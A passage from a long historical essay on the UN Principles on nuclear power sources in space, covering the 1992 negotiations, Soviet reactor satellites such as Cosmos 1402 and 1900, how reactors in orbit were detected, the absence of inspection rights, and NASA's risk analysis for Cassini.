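The American objections grew out of an earlier agreement. By February 1981, the technical working group set up after Cosmos 954 had approved a report concluding that states could use nuclear power safely in space if they met all necessary safety requirements. The report described general measures and left design details to engineers. The legal subcommittee was then supposed to turn the report into legal principles.

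On 30 March 1981 Canada submitted a new working paper to the legal subcommittee in Geneva. Bennett regards this as a betrayal of the report that Canada had just helped to write. He repeats a rumour that the Canadians wanted to hurt the United States for changing its position on the Law of the Sea Treaty. The rumour rests on what American delegates told him about a private conversation.

A simpler explanation is that the technical report met only part of what countries had asked for. Canada had pressed for a set of principles since February 1978, and that April, according to Christol, fifteen countries gave the legal subcommittee a paper on safety, notice, emergency help, responsibility and damages. The technical report did not specify what warning a country under a falling satellite could expect or who would pay for any damage.

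Because COPUOS needed consensus, Cold War disputes could delay any agreement. The delegations agreed on the text on re-entry warnings in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, but not on the safety rules. Bennett blames his own side for part of the delay. In the early 1980s, he writes, a few State Department officials used the talks to embarrass the Soviet Union. When Cosmos 1900 was at risk of falling to Earth in 1988, they suddenly wanted a quick agreement, whatever its technical content. By then the Soviet delegation had stopped objecting.

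In the spring of 1990 both subcommittees accepted Principle 3, with American consent. Bennett says the American delegation had acted without technical advice from NASA or the Defense Department, and that the text contradicted long-standing American policy. A month after the technical subcommittee agreed, the Americans informally suggested changes, but other delegations told them they could not break the consensus.

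### The American objections

In January 1991 a group of American specialists met in Albuquerque to draw up the smallest set of changes they could accept. They objected most strongly to the dose limit. They reasoned that a government can limit exposure from a device that is working normally, but that an accident is by definition out of control, and nobody sets a maximum number of injuries for plane crashes. They wanted a standard based on risk, which would consider both the size of a dose and its probability.

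The IAEA partly agreed. It told COPUOS in 1991 that relying only on individual dose limits was inappropriate, and warned that the rules might be out of date from the start because they followed the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which had just issued new recommendations. This support gives the objection more weight than American officials alone could, because the IAEA had no missions of its own to protect.

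Another complaint was that the ban on starting a reactor before it reached orbit would, as written, have prevented engineers from running it briefly on the ground at almost no power to check that it worked. Such a test creates very few fission products, and without it a state might launch a reactor that could not power its own move to a higher orbit. The Americans also disliked the word "foreseeable", arguing that a designer can foresee almost any accident and that no one could build a reasonable car if it had to withstand all of them.

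Jasentuliyana reports that critics suspected another motive, that the United States wanted to weaken the Principles to protect its space nuclear programme, which was then working on power sources for missile defence. Both explanations could be true. The testing objection was plainly sound and the dose objection had outside support, but nearly every proposed change would also have given American designers more freedom.

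### The compromise of 1992

Many delegations had some sympathy with the technical points but feared that reopening Principle 3 would unravel the rest. They therefore left Principle 3 as it was and redefined its terms in Principle 2. "Foreseeable" and "all possible" now referred to events that are "credible" for the purposes of safety analysis. Starting a reactor no longer included a zero-power test, and defence in depth no longer required a backup for every component. Terekhov observed that the paragraph containing these definitions looked more like an important principle in its own right than a list of definitions.

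According to Bennett, excluding nuclear propulsion was another concession to the United States. Benko and colleagues otherwise defend the text, but they regretted this loophole, since a reactor built for propulsion still has to be launched from Earth.

In June 1992 the chairman of COPUOS proposed a complete text, and the 53-member committee accepted it unchanged. Brazil's delegate said it embodied an "equal distribution of discontent".

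The United States did not block the agreement, but it did not promise to follow it. On 28 October 1992, its representative told a General Assembly committee that parts of the text lacked the clarity and technical validity needed to guide safe use, and that the United States would continue to apply its own approach. On 2 December, twelve days before the final adoption, the White House science adviser, Allan Bromley, wrote to NASA and the Departments of Defense and Energy that the country's own review process would remain the standard for launches carrying nuclear power sources. Until the necessary technical revisions were made, he wrote, the government "will not look to these flawed principles as standards of review".

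The Clinton administration took a softer tone, finding American practice fully consistent with the "overall objective and intent" of the Principles while specifying that this did not mean it approved of any particular provision. It also expected no effect on the nuclear missions then planned.

Bennett concludes that the Principles are so inaccurate and inconsistent that they offer almost no useful guidance. Jasentuliyana replies that technology will always be ahead of the rules, so waiting for perfect ones would mean having none. Benko and colleagues add that governments had explicitly recognised a need to regulate radioactivity in space for the first time, and that both countries that had flown nuclear sources took part in the drafting. They hoped a treaty might follow.

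The critics' strongest objections are to Principle 3. The drafters had won agreement on it with phrases such as "sufficiently high" and "highly reliable", as Christol points out, and then redefined some of the firmer words. But Bennett's technical objections hardly apply to the duties to publish an assessment and to warn other countries, which do not depend on an agreed dose limit. Those duties were also new commitments for governments that had told Canada so little in 1978, although compliance would depend entirely on their own good faith.

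Both sides could accept the text partly because they expected to change it. In 1990 Canada had proposed a review within ten years. Principle 11 shortened this to two years, and American experts were told that their concerns would be dealt with then. Terekhov pointed out that only the General Assembly could formally reopen the text, and that it would have to do so by 14 December 1994. When the subcommittees discussed this in 1993, some delegations argued that an immediate revision would suggest the Principles were flawed and so weaken them. The text has not been revised since 1992.

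## Soviet reactor satellites and the absence of inspection

All but one of the reactors known to have run in space were Soviet. Nearly all the Soviet reactors powered naval radar satellites like Cosmos 954, and the last of these satellites was launched in March 1988, more than four years before the General Assembly adopted the Principles. Foreign governments and private scientists learned a surprising amount about this secret programme without inspecting it, but they could not find out whether its safety systems could be trusted.

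### Radar satellites in low orbit

A radar pulse spreads out on its way down to a ship, and the reflection spreads out again on its way back. Each leg weakens the signal with the square of the distance R, so the echo weakens with the fourth power:

echo ∝ (1/R²) × (1/R²) = 1/R⁴

Soviet radar satellites had to fly low to detect ships, and a compact reactor gave them power without the drag of large solar panels, as Primack, Abrams and colleagues explain in *Space Reactor Arms Control* (1989). A ship's echo would have been about 200 times weaker at 950 kilometres, where Soviet controllers parked the used reactors, than at the satellites' working height of 250 kilometres.

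Bennett (1992), in *Soviet Space Nuclear Reactor Incidents*, estimated, partly from the debris of Cosmos 954, that the reactor core was at most 24 centimetres across and 64 centimetres long. It produced about 100 kilowatts of heat and a few kilowatts of electricity. Aftergood (1989), in *Background on Space Nuclear Power*, lists 33 radar satellites that reached orbit with a reactor from December 1967 onwards, besides one launch failure in 1973 and a possible one in 1969. Early flights often lasted a day or less, while later ones typically lasted two or three months. The reactors of Cosmos 954 and Cosmos 1402 fell back to Earth, and the other 31 are still in orbit.

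In 1980 the Soviet delegation told COPUOS that if a satellite failed to boost its reactor into a disposal orbit, a backup system would disperse the core so finely that nobody under the fallout would receive more than 5 mSv in the first year. Engineers elsewhere could have tested these claims against design data, but Bennett writes that the Soviet Union never supplied any. Through two accidents and a decade of UN debate, it shared its safety criteria without the analysis needed to show that its reactors met them.

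### Cosmos 1402

The backup got its first real use after the boost system of Cosmos 1402 failed on 28 December 1982. The satellite separated into three pieces, one of them the bare reactor core. The main body re-entered over the Indian Ocean on 23 January 1983 and the core over the South Atlantic on 7 February.

The Soviet Union sent the UN a note on 29 December and four more by 9 February, a clear improvement on 1978, when it had given Canada no warning. But the notes described events as favourably as possible. In the passage that Bennett quotes, the satellite "on command from earth, ended its active existence", after which its safety system split it up so that the core would burn. A reader could easily have taken this for the normal end of a mission unless they knew that the reactor should have gone up to 950 kilometres.

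Moscow then reported that the core had burned up completely. Researchers later found excess uranium-235 in the stratosphere, which shows that much of the core dispersed at high altitude but does not rule out fragments reaching the sea. Their estimate of 44 kilograms must be rough, since such a reactor held only about 31 kilograms of fuel. An American government study put the expected toll at fewer than 0.03 cancer deaths, but it assumed complete burn-up, which the Soviet engineers had asserted without documenting.

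### The near-failure of Cosmos 1900

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1900 on 12 December 1987, and Soviet controllers lost radio contact with it the following April. They said nothing publicly for about a month. Geoffrey Perry, who led a British group of amateur satellite trackers, noticed that the satellite had stopped making the regular boosts that kept it in orbit, and told journalists. British television carried the story on 10 May. An American Air Force spokesman replied that the satellite appeared to be stable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). By 13 May both Soviet and American sources had confirmed that it was coming down.

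James Oberg, a writer on Soviet disasters, stressed in The Christian Science Monitor's *The nuclear waste that fell to earth* (1988) that the amateurs had been right, that the American military spokesman had been wrong, and that the Soviet government had spoken only after someone else did. Outsiders could see that the satellite was sinking but could not tell what its safety equipment would do. Oberg predicted that the core would fall inside the satellite and scatter dangerous pieces, because he thought any automatic safety device would already have fired. But on 30 September, days before the expected re-entry, an automatic system separated the reactor and boosted it to an orbit between 693 and 761 kilometres high.

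Official information improved as the summer went on. The Soviet government had registered the satellite with the UN on 7 March, and UNOOSA's *Information Furnished in Conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (1988) lists six later additions to the entry. Three of them, dated 30 September, 4 October and 7 October, dealt with Cosmos 1900. The Los Angeles Times reported that in late September the Soviet news agency Tass gave a re-entry window of 4 to 8 October and described the two safety systems. The Soviet government also sent a report to the IAEA and released the kind of reactor details Canada had badly wanted in 1978, including the number of fuel elements (37) and the amount of highly enriched fuel (31.1 kilograms). The Chernobyl accident, the 1986 convention on early notification and the policy of glasnost probably all contributed to this openness, though how much each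 contributed is a matter of inference.

Soviet engineers also put the chance that both the boost and the dispersal of the core would fail at 1 in 10,000, again without publishing a supporting analysis. The boost had failed on two of 33 flights, or about one in sixteen. If that rate still held and the two systems failed independently, the ejection system would have had to fail no more than about once in 600 attempts to meet the Soviet estimate. Soviet satellites had ejected about sixteen cores by then, far too few to establish such a rate. The newer satellites had automatic triggers that should have made the boost more reliable, but an outside reviewer would have wanted to examine how much more reliable.

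Bennett cites a study for the US Department of Energy that expected the rescued reactor to stay in orbit for about 500 years. That may be too long, since he gives a lifetime of just "over 300 years" for two other Soviet reactors that went into higher orbits with less drag. Anyone with a good radar could measure these orbits, but how long a reactor would stay in them was still an estimate.

### Coolant in the disposal orbits

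The redesign after Cosmos 954 unintentionally created space debris. From Cosmos 1176 in 1980 onwards, the satellites normally ejected their cores even after a successful boost, so that the bare core would burn up more completely when it eventually came down. According to *The NaK Population* (2019), ejection opened the cooling circuit and released its liquid sodium-potassium coolant. The metal formed droplets, mostly millimetres to centimetres wide, which American radar has tracked as a distinct class of debris. At orbital speeds, even a small droplet can damage a satellite.

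A second leak came from a new reactor type, Topaz, which the Soviet Union tested in 1987 on Cosmos 1818 and Cosmos 1867, at an altitude of about 800 kilometres. Around 4 July 2008, Cosmos 1818 shed at least 30 small objects. According to *Russia Downplays Danger of Leaking Nuclear Satellite*, NASA thought they might be coolant that sunlight had melted.

Ejecting the reactor core reduced the danger to people on the ground but increased the danger to other spacecraft, because it released coolant into orbit. If the Soviet Union had published a safety analysis of the new system, foreign engineers might have asked where the coolant would go. It did not, and they worked this out from radar echoes years later.

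### How astronomers found running reactors

In 1980 NASA launched the Solar Maximum Mission, a satellite for studying the Sun. Its gamma-ray spectrometer soon began to pick up signals from reactors on Soviet satellites, beginning with Cosmos 1176.

The instrument detected the reactor satellites in two ways. When one passed within about 500 kilometres, the instrument recorded gamma rays directly from its reactor. At distances of up to a few thousand kilometres, it detected positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons. Energetic gamma rays from the reactor create pairs of electrons and positrons in the satellite's outer skin, and some of these escape into space, where the Earth's magnetic field traps them. When the Solar Maximum Mission flew through such a cloud, the positrons annihilated with electrons in its structure, producing gamma rays with an energy of 511 kiloelectronvolts, an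 unmistakable sign of annihilation.

Share, Kurfess and Messina (1989) describe in *Monitoring Sources of Nuclear Radiation in Space* how quickly the spectrometer could identify a new reactor. Cosmos 1818 went into a higher orbit than any radar satellite before it, so its power source was not obvious. The spectrometer detected positrons about five hours after launch. Four hours later the two satellites passed 438 kilometres apart, and direct gamma rays confirmed that Cosmos 1818 carried a reactor. Over the next months the team also found that the reactor's power varied by no more than about half from day to day.

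Four papers in *Science* made the findings public on 28 April 1989. One reported that in April 1988 a gamma-ray telescope, carried by balloon because the atmosphere absorbs gamma rays, had detected four Soviet reactors in a short time. American officials had kept the earlier satellite detections secret for eight years, according to the title of an article listed in the Congressional Record Index's *Astronomy* (1989). The reactors mattered to astronomers because their positrons blinded the gamma-ray burst detector on Ginga, a Japanese satellite, about a fifth of the time.

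### Could anyone have verified a ban?

In May 1988 the Federation of American Scientists and a committee of Soviet scientists proposed a ban on reactors in Earth orbit. The proposal would have allowed reactors for deep space and limited tests of them in orbit. The physicist Joel Primack and several colleagues then worked out whether anyone could verify compliance with the ban.

Primack, Pinto and Prilutsky (1989), in *Detection of Space Reactors by their Gamma-ray and Positron Emissions*, used the SP-100 as their example, an American reactor under development mainly for missile defence. With about 2.5 megawatts of heat, it would have been some 25 times as powerful as a Soviet radar satellite's reactor. Gamma radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so an instrument can detect a reactor out to

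d = √(F₁ / Fₘᵢₙ) metres,

where F₁ is the number of gamma rays crossing each square centimetre per second at one metre from the core, and Fₘᵢₙ is the smallest flux the instrument can pick out from the background. For an unshielded SP-100, F₁ is about 4.4 × 10¹¹. COMPTEL, a telescope that NASA planned to launch in 1990, could detect about 7 × 10⁻³ in an observation of 100 seconds. The result is roughly 8 million metres, or 8,000 kilometres.

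Shielding the reactor on all sides would have reduced its detection range to 650 kilometres but added several tonnes. Switching it off would have reduced the range to a tenth within a day. Even with shielding, an SP-100 in low orbit would have come within COMPTEL's range about once a day.

A running reactor also has to get rid of its waste heat. Hafemeister (1989), in *Infrared monitoring of nuclear power in space*, concluded that existing telescopes could detect operating reactors with very high confidence. Radioisotope generators, which are much cooler and weaker, would be harder to find.

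| Method | Target | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays, Solar Maximum Mission | Soviet radar satellites | about 500 km, observed |
| Positrons, Solar Maximum Mission | Soviet radar satellites | a few thousand km, observed |
| Gamma rays, COMPTEL | SP-100, unshielded | 8,000 km, calculated |
| Gamma rays, COMPTEL | SP-100, shielded | 650 km, calculated |
| Gamma rays, COMPTEL | SP-100, unshielded, off for a day | 800 km, calculated |
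| Infrared telescopes | running reactors | beyond 40,000 km, calculated |

Primack and colleagues concluded that "a powerful reactor is essentially impossible to hide" and that a ban would be verifiable. They wanted the ban largely because it would obstruct space weapons, so they had a reason to find verification easy, but the observations support their conclusion for running reactors. They acknowledged an exception for a reactor that a state puts into orbit and never switches on, and thought inspecting payloads before launch would be the best way to find one. They considered the danger small because no government would spend billions on launching powerful reactors it had never tested in space, and others would detect the tests.

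### Detection says little about safety

A ban on reactors in orbit is unusually easy to verify, because detecting gamma rays from a single running reactor is enough to show a violation. The Principles allow reactors under certain conditions, and most of those conditions cannot be checked by detecting gamma rays.

One rule is that a reactor must stay off until it reaches its operating orbit. Data from the Solar Maximum Mission could not show whether Cosmos 1818 had done this, because the mission first detected the satellite five hours after launch. By then, the positrons would have looked the same even if the reactor had started during the ascent, which takes minutes. The radiation contained some information about the reactor's design. Share and colleagues could fit their data with a model that combined uranium fission, molybdenum and boron, but other combinations of materials would also have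 fitted.

The fate of Cosmos 954, Cosmos 1402 and Cosmos 1900 depended on whether a rocket fired and whether the core came free. The eleven radar satellites that the spectrometer observed up to 1986 gave off much the same radiation, which could not be used to judge the reliability of a booster. Outsiders would have needed the test records for that. The American and Canadian studies of health risk were independent of Moscow, but they relied on wreckage, published hints and assumptions. Bennett accepted their conclusion that the actual risks were low, though he thought it unfortunate that such studies were made publicly available only after an accident.

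### What the negotiators asked for

Canada's demands for rules on safety, warnings and compensation made slow progress. According to Rossi y Costa, Canada revised its legal working paper two years in a row without winning agreement, and the first consensus on re-entry warnings came in 1983, the year Cosmos 1402 fell.

No delegation is known to have proposed that foreigners inspect a reactor or review a safety assessment, though only a full search of the committee's working papers could confirm that none did. The closest known topics are an abandoned plan for a separate announcement before launch and a 1993 discussion, which reached no conclusion, about what a state could do if it disagreed with an assessment.

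Arms control proposals were bolder. The Soviet Union offered in 1988 to station permanent inspectors at every launch site to keep weapons out of space. American and Soviet scientists suggested checking payloads to prevent hidden reactors. Under either proposal, inspectors would have seen whether a reactor was on board, but they would not have been responsible for deciding whether it was safe.

### Why nobody gained a right to inspect

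No known document states why the Principles lack an inspection clause. Several reasons are plausible, and some documented facts support each one, but linking those facts to the clause's absence requires inference.

Military secrecy is the most obvious explanation for the absence of inspection, but it does not explain the final text of 1992 very well. The Soviet radar satellites were the main near-term target of the American anti-satellite programme, according to Primack and colleagues, and the US Navy used decoys and jamming against them, so their designers had good reason to keep foreigners away. The United States had secrets too, since missile defence was the main reason for developing the SP-100 reactor. By 1992, however, the Soviet Union had dissolved and the radar satellites had stopped flying. NASA's plutonium-powered probes were openly civilian, and no foreign government had a right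 to inspect those either.

The forum also mattered because the committee dealt only with peaceful uses and decided by consensus, so either of the two countries that had flown nuclear sources could block a text. The Soviet Union's documented resistance to even a working group suggests that it would have opposed a proposal for inspectors in 1978, and a delegation that expected a refusal may not have asked. Yet the same committee could evidently agree to inspection on the Moon, where no country yet had anything to hide. It had helped to draft Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, which opens stations there to visits, and had agreed on similar provisions in the Moon Agreement of 1979.

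The Principles' legal form is a weaker explanation. A General Assembly resolution cannot compel a state to admit inspectors, but it can create a body of experts to carry out voluntary reviews. In 1955 the Assembly set up a scientific committee to evaluate the effects of atomic radiation, as ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames note in *International law and nuclear energy*. It could have asked a similar panel to comment on published safety assessments. The IAEA's statute also already allowed the agency to apply its safety standards to any state's activities at that state's request.

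The IAEA carries out inspections, known as safeguards, to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The recognised nuclear-weapon states need not, although both superpowers had voluntarily opened some civilian facilities by 1985. Because of this exemption, no international inspector had to account for the uranium in a Soviet radar satellite before launch, even though the satellite carried roughly the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Even full safeguards would not have shown whether the booster worked, because safeguards inspectors check only the amount of material.

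The small number of users could explain the absence of inspection in two ways, though neither is well documented. Only two countries flew nuclear sources, rarely with more than a few launches a year, so a permanent inspectorate may have seemed extravagant. Most other members also had little to bargain with, because they had no launches of their own to open to inspection in return. However, a handful of launches would cost little to inspect, and two countries can agree more easily than a hundred.

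The custom of national responsibility best explains the absence of inspection. According to ElBaradei and colleagues, it was accepted that national authorities bear the primary responsibility for regulating nuclear energy. IAEA safety standards were mandatory only for projects that received the agency's help. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power stations, which opened for signature in 1994. Even this convention relied on members reporting on themselves. A right to inspect space reactors for safety would therefore have gone beyond anything the same governments accepted for far larger reactors on the ground.

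This would explain why the silence covered civilian missions as well as military ones, and why it outlasted the Cold War. It also fits US domestic practice. Primack and colleagues complained that the United States had no licensing procedure for space reactors, only a classified review by a panel from the sponsoring agencies, and that the panel published only its final report. But custom is not a full explanation. During the 1980s the IAEA began sending teams of foreign experts to review power stations when governments invited them, and nothing in the custom prevented a launching state from inviting such a team to look at a spacecraft.

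### Inspectors at missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that the superpowers could accept intrusive inspection while COPUOS was negotiating the Principles. The treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each country visited the other's missile bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice for thirteen years. Each side also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

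Both governments were therefore willing to negotiate over secrecy when they had enough to gain. Each gave the other access and removed a weapon that the other feared. A safety inspection of Cosmos 1900 would have offered Moscow no comparable gain. An exchange in which Washington gave up the SP-100 and Moscow gave up its radar satellites might have, and the scientists proposed roughly that in 1988. That September a Soviet foreign ministry official told the American scientists that his government would consider a mutual ban very seriously, though it had not accepted Carter's proposal for one a decade earlier.

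The INF inspectors also had a simpler task. Once the last missiles had been eliminated, the treaty allowed none, so any that an inspector found was a violation. Inspectors did not have to judge whether the other side's estimate of an accident risk was sound. The treaty is therefore good evidence that the two powers could have verified a ban on reactors, but much weaker evidence that they could have verified the quality of a safety assessment.

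Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and by then neither side had inspectors who could help settle the dispute. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

### A binding ban that nobody can check

The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but, unlike the INF Treaty, provides no inspectors to check compliance with its ban. Early in 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. In May, Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, said Russia had not deployed it, but that a detonation could make low orbits unusable for some time. Press reports citing American officials linked the project to Cosmos 2553, which Russia had launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit at 2,000 kilometres. The Russian defence ministry said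 the satellite was testing new instruments under radiation. Bart Hendrickx, who tracks Russian satellites, thinks this explanation was probably a cover story for a military radar satellite, because the manufacturer had built only radar satellites since 2000.

These accounts come from the Outer Space Institute, which considers it unlikely that Russia will put a weapon in orbit. The institute suggests that Russia may instead be developing something it does not plan to use, or trying to create uncertainty among NATO countries. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban, and Russia vetoed their resolution.

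A satellite hundreds of kilometres away cannot detect an unexploded nuclear warhead because the warhead emits far too little radiation. A reactor that has not been switched on presents a similar problem, and it was the only case in which Primack and his colleagues thought someone would have to examine the payload before launch.

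## Cassini: a launching state assesses its own mission

NASA launched the Cassini spacecraft to Saturn on 15 October 1997, almost five years after the General Assembly adopted the Principles. Its three radioisotope generators held 32.7 kilograms of plutonium dioxide, or about 402,000 curies, some 24 times what SNAP-9A released in 1964. Before the launch, NASA published an estimate of how many people an accident might kill and showed enough of the arithmetic for a reader to follow it.

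The most powerful American rocket, the Titan IV/Centaur, could not send Cassini straight to Saturn, so the spacecraft had to gain speed by flying close to Venus (twice), Earth and Jupiter. It was due to pass about 1,160 kilometres from Earth in August 1999. A mistake could have brought it into the atmosphere fast enough to damage its generators and release plutonium. Controllers therefore kept it on a path that would miss Earth by a wide margin, and planned to move it closer in small steps over the last 50 days before the flyby. This account comes from *Space Exploration* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which conducts investigations for Congress.

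NASA had considered alternatives. Its Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded that solar panels large enough to work at Saturn, where sunlight is about 1 per cent as strong as at Earth, would be too heavy to launch. A launch in 2001 could have replaced the Earth flyby with a third pass of Venus, but it would have required a new engine, delayed arrival from 2004 to 2011 and met only the minimum scientific goals.

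### From a failed rocket to a number of deaths

American law requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that could significantly affect the environment. NASA issued one for Cassini in 1995 and updated it in the *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement for the Cassini Mission* (1997). Both statements used probabilistic risk analysis.

The 1997 analysis began with 19 possible accidents and a probability for each. Most were launch failures, such as the rocket exploding on the pad or the spacecraft falling back before reaching orbit. The probabilities ranged from about 1 in 80 for one type of fall to about 1 in 13 trillion for one type of explosion. A probability that small can only come from a calculation, because no flight record could confirm it.

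Contractors for the Department of Energy, which supplied the generators, then worked out what each accident would do to the plutonium. Over twelve years, engineers had smashed generator parts into hard surfaces, hit them with fragments and exposed them to burning rocket propellant. The contractors fed the results into a computer program that simulated each launch accident thousands of times. They estimated the chance of an accident threatening the plutonium at 1 in 36, and concluded that only about a tenth of such accidents would release any.

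Other models tracked the released particles through the air, soil and food, and added up the radiation people would receive over 50 years, assuming no evacuation or clean-up. Analysts commonly estimate deaths by assuming about one fatal cancer for every 20 sieverts of total dose, however many people share it. NASA included even very small doses in its main results. Its fact sheet *Explaining The Risks of The Cassini Mission* calls the method conservative because the real toll would be lower if such doses are harmless.

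Finally, the analysts multiplied the probability of a release in each phase of the mission by the average number of deaths it would cause.

| Phase | Chance of a release | Average deaths if it happens | Risk, 1997 (expected deaths) | Risk, 1995 (expected deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 19,200 | 0.11 | 0.0000055 | not covered |
| Early launch | 1 in 1,490 | 0.082 | 0.000055 | 0.00000046 |
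| Late launch | 1 in 476 | 0.044 | 0.000092 | 0.00000037 |
| Earth flyby | 1 in 1.25 million | 120 | 0.000098 | 0.0017 |
| Whole mission | 1 in 357 | 0.089 | 0.00025 | 0.0017 |

### The flyby calculation

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated the chance that Cassini would hit the Earth during the flyby at 8.0 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 1.25 million. It set out its reasoning in NASA's *Cassini Earth Swingby Plan Supplement* (1997), which has a section entitled "Why Cassini Will Not Impact the Earth".

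Cassini carried plutonium both in its generators and in more than a hundred small heaters, so the calculation has two parts. NASA gave the chance of a release from the generators as 6.3 × 10⁻⁷, which means that about 79 per cent of crashes would release some of their fuel. Such a release would cause 140 deaths on average. The heaters would release some fuel in every crash and cause 13 deaths. The published figures then multiply out as follows:

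generators: 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.79 × 140 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁵

heaters: 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ × 1 × 13 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵

total: 9.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.000098 expected deaths

Multiplying probability by average deaths gives almost the same result for a crash during the flyby as for a late launch accident. A release late in the launch was about 2,600 times more likely but would probably have killed nobody. A crash during the flyby would have killed 120 people on average, and more than 320 in one case out of twenty. It would also have contaminated about 15 square kilometres badly enough for the authorities to consider action. Someone who cares more about one large disaster than about many small ones would not treat these risks as equal.

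In an average flyby crash, the most exposed person would have received 5.1 sieverts over 50 years, or roughly 100 mSv a year, a hundred times the limit in the Principles. Cassini could comply only if the crash fell under Principle 3's exception for "low-probability" accidents, and NASA's own laboratory estimated that probability.

### Why the estimates changed

Between 1995 and 1997 the estimated flyby risk fell to about a seventeenth of its earlier value. In *A Scientific Critique of the Accident Risks from the Cassini Space Mission*, the physicist Michio Kaku cites NASA's original figure of 2,300 deaths for the worst credible accident. If that figure lay behind the 1995 risk of 0.0017, the probability of a crash would have been about 1 in 1.35 million, almost the same as in 1997. Nearly all of the fall would then have come from a lower estimate of how many people a crash would kill.

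NASA attributed the change to more detailed studies of re-entry, which indicated that more of the generators' parts would survive, so less plutonium would vaporise in the upper atmosphere and spread around the world. This is plausible but was difficult to test. The experiments had simulated re-entry from Earth orbit, which is slower than an accidental re-entry during a flyby. In *Probabilistic Analysis of the Inadvertent Reentry*, a survey of these calculations, Frank (2000) stresses that they extrapolate far beyond existing knowledge.

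The launch risk estimates rose by a larger factor than the flyby estimate fell, about 120-fold for early launch and 250-fold for late launch. In 1995 the analysts had not thought of any accident before lift-off that could release plutonium, but two years later they put the chance of such a release at 1 in 19,200. NASA correctly reported that the total risk was lower than before, but only because the flyby risk, which had made up most of the 1995 total, had fallen.

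The 1997 supplement included a study of uncertainty in the generator risks. The best estimate for the whole mission was 0.00023 expected deaths, with a range from 0.0000083 to 0.019. The upper end is about 80 times the best estimate but still means only about one expected death per 50 such missions.

Both 1995 launch estimates fall below the ranges NASA gave for the same phases in 1997. Such ranges cannot account for accidents the analysts overlooked, so the 1997 ranges may also have been too narrow.

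### Review inside the government

A presidential directive required another check on the analysis. Soon after the Cassini programme began in October 1989, NASA convened an Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel. The government formed a new panel for each mission. The panel's four coordinators came from NASA, the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the Environmental Protection Agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, supplied a technical adviser. About 50 experts from inside and outside government helped them. In 1992, the White House had preferred this kind of review to the Principles.

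According to GAO, the panel did its own calculations and reported no significant differences from the project's results. Shockley (2023) reports in *Literature Review*, a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that the panel's experts on launch accidents calculated a smaller release of plutonium than the project had, and its experts on re-entry calculated a lower risk. The panel accepted the project's findings for other unlikely accidents. The two accounts are compatible, because an estimate could be several times lower and still fall well within such wide ranges. But the panel's report is not public, so outsiders cannot see how large the differences were.

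*The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel's Galileo safety evaluation report*, from an earlier Jupiter mission, describes the coordinators as independent of the programme they evaluated. They were independent as individuals, and usually came from their agencies' safety or inspection offices. In 1986 coordinators told Congress that they saw their work as a service to the White House science office, not to their own agencies. One argument for having three agencies on the panel was that one of them would usually have no part in the mission, but all three had a part in Cassini. NASA ran the mission, Energy supplied the generators and Defense provided the rocket, so only the Environmental Protection Agency's coordinator came from an agency without a stake in the launch.

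Even so, a panel like this could change a design. In 1968 an earlier interagency panel reviewed the generator that Apollo astronauts would take to the Moon. It calculated that an accidental re-entry of the lunar module could scatter the plutonium, and proposed designing the generator to survive re-entry instead of breaking up. Two years later the Apollo 13 generator came back through the atmosphere with no measurable release. In this case the panel's access to the design and its competence to redo the analysis mattered more than its independence from the government.

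The panel did not recommend for or against a launch. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made that decision. It read the analyses, consulted other experts and approved Cassini in October 1997. NASA also asked a separate group of experts to check the estimated probability of a flyby crash, and they found the estimate sound and reasonable. Every mission the interagency panels reviewed was approved. This is weak evidence that the reviews were a formality, because a review can also work by getting a problem fixed before anyone has to refuse permission.

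GAO works for Congress, so it was more independent of the project than the panel was. Its staff read the panel's report but did not try to verify the risk estimates, and they finished their work after the launch.

### Critics and the court

Environmental law also gave the public a formal role. NASA (2023) has put online the letters it received about the 1995 statement, alongside its numbered replies. The main issues included solar power, the properties of plutonium and the risk analysis.

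Kaku reviewed the 1995 statement line by line and argued that it consistently understated the risks, so that even 2,300 deaths could be far too low. NASA instead lowered its next estimate for the flyby. Test data and the panel's calculations supported the lower figure, which makes it more credible than Kaku's, though not certain. For the launch, however, NASA's own revision showed that the 1995 statement had understated the risk more than a hundredfold.

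Russell Hoffman, another critic, sent NASA a 36-point commentary on the draft supplement. NASA printed it in the final version with a full rebuttal, and Hoffman (1997) replied in *Laugh, Cry, Be Angry, Do Something...(part 2)*. The exchange put both sides' arguments on record, but nobody had to decide who was right. NASA attributed its revised figures to continuing safety analysis, not to the critics' comments.

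Opponents also asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the launch, in *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton*. Mirmina and Den Herder (2005), in *Nuclear Power Sources and Future Space Exploration*, explain that an American court can set aside an agency's environmental decision only on narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or capricious. The court concluded that NASA had shown that solar power was infeasible and had adequately considered possible accidents and health risks. Judges are far more independent of NASA than the review panel was, but under this test the court did not have to decide whether 120 deaths was a good estimate. Mirmina was a NASA lawyer, although the article gives the authors' personal views.

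### What the UN received

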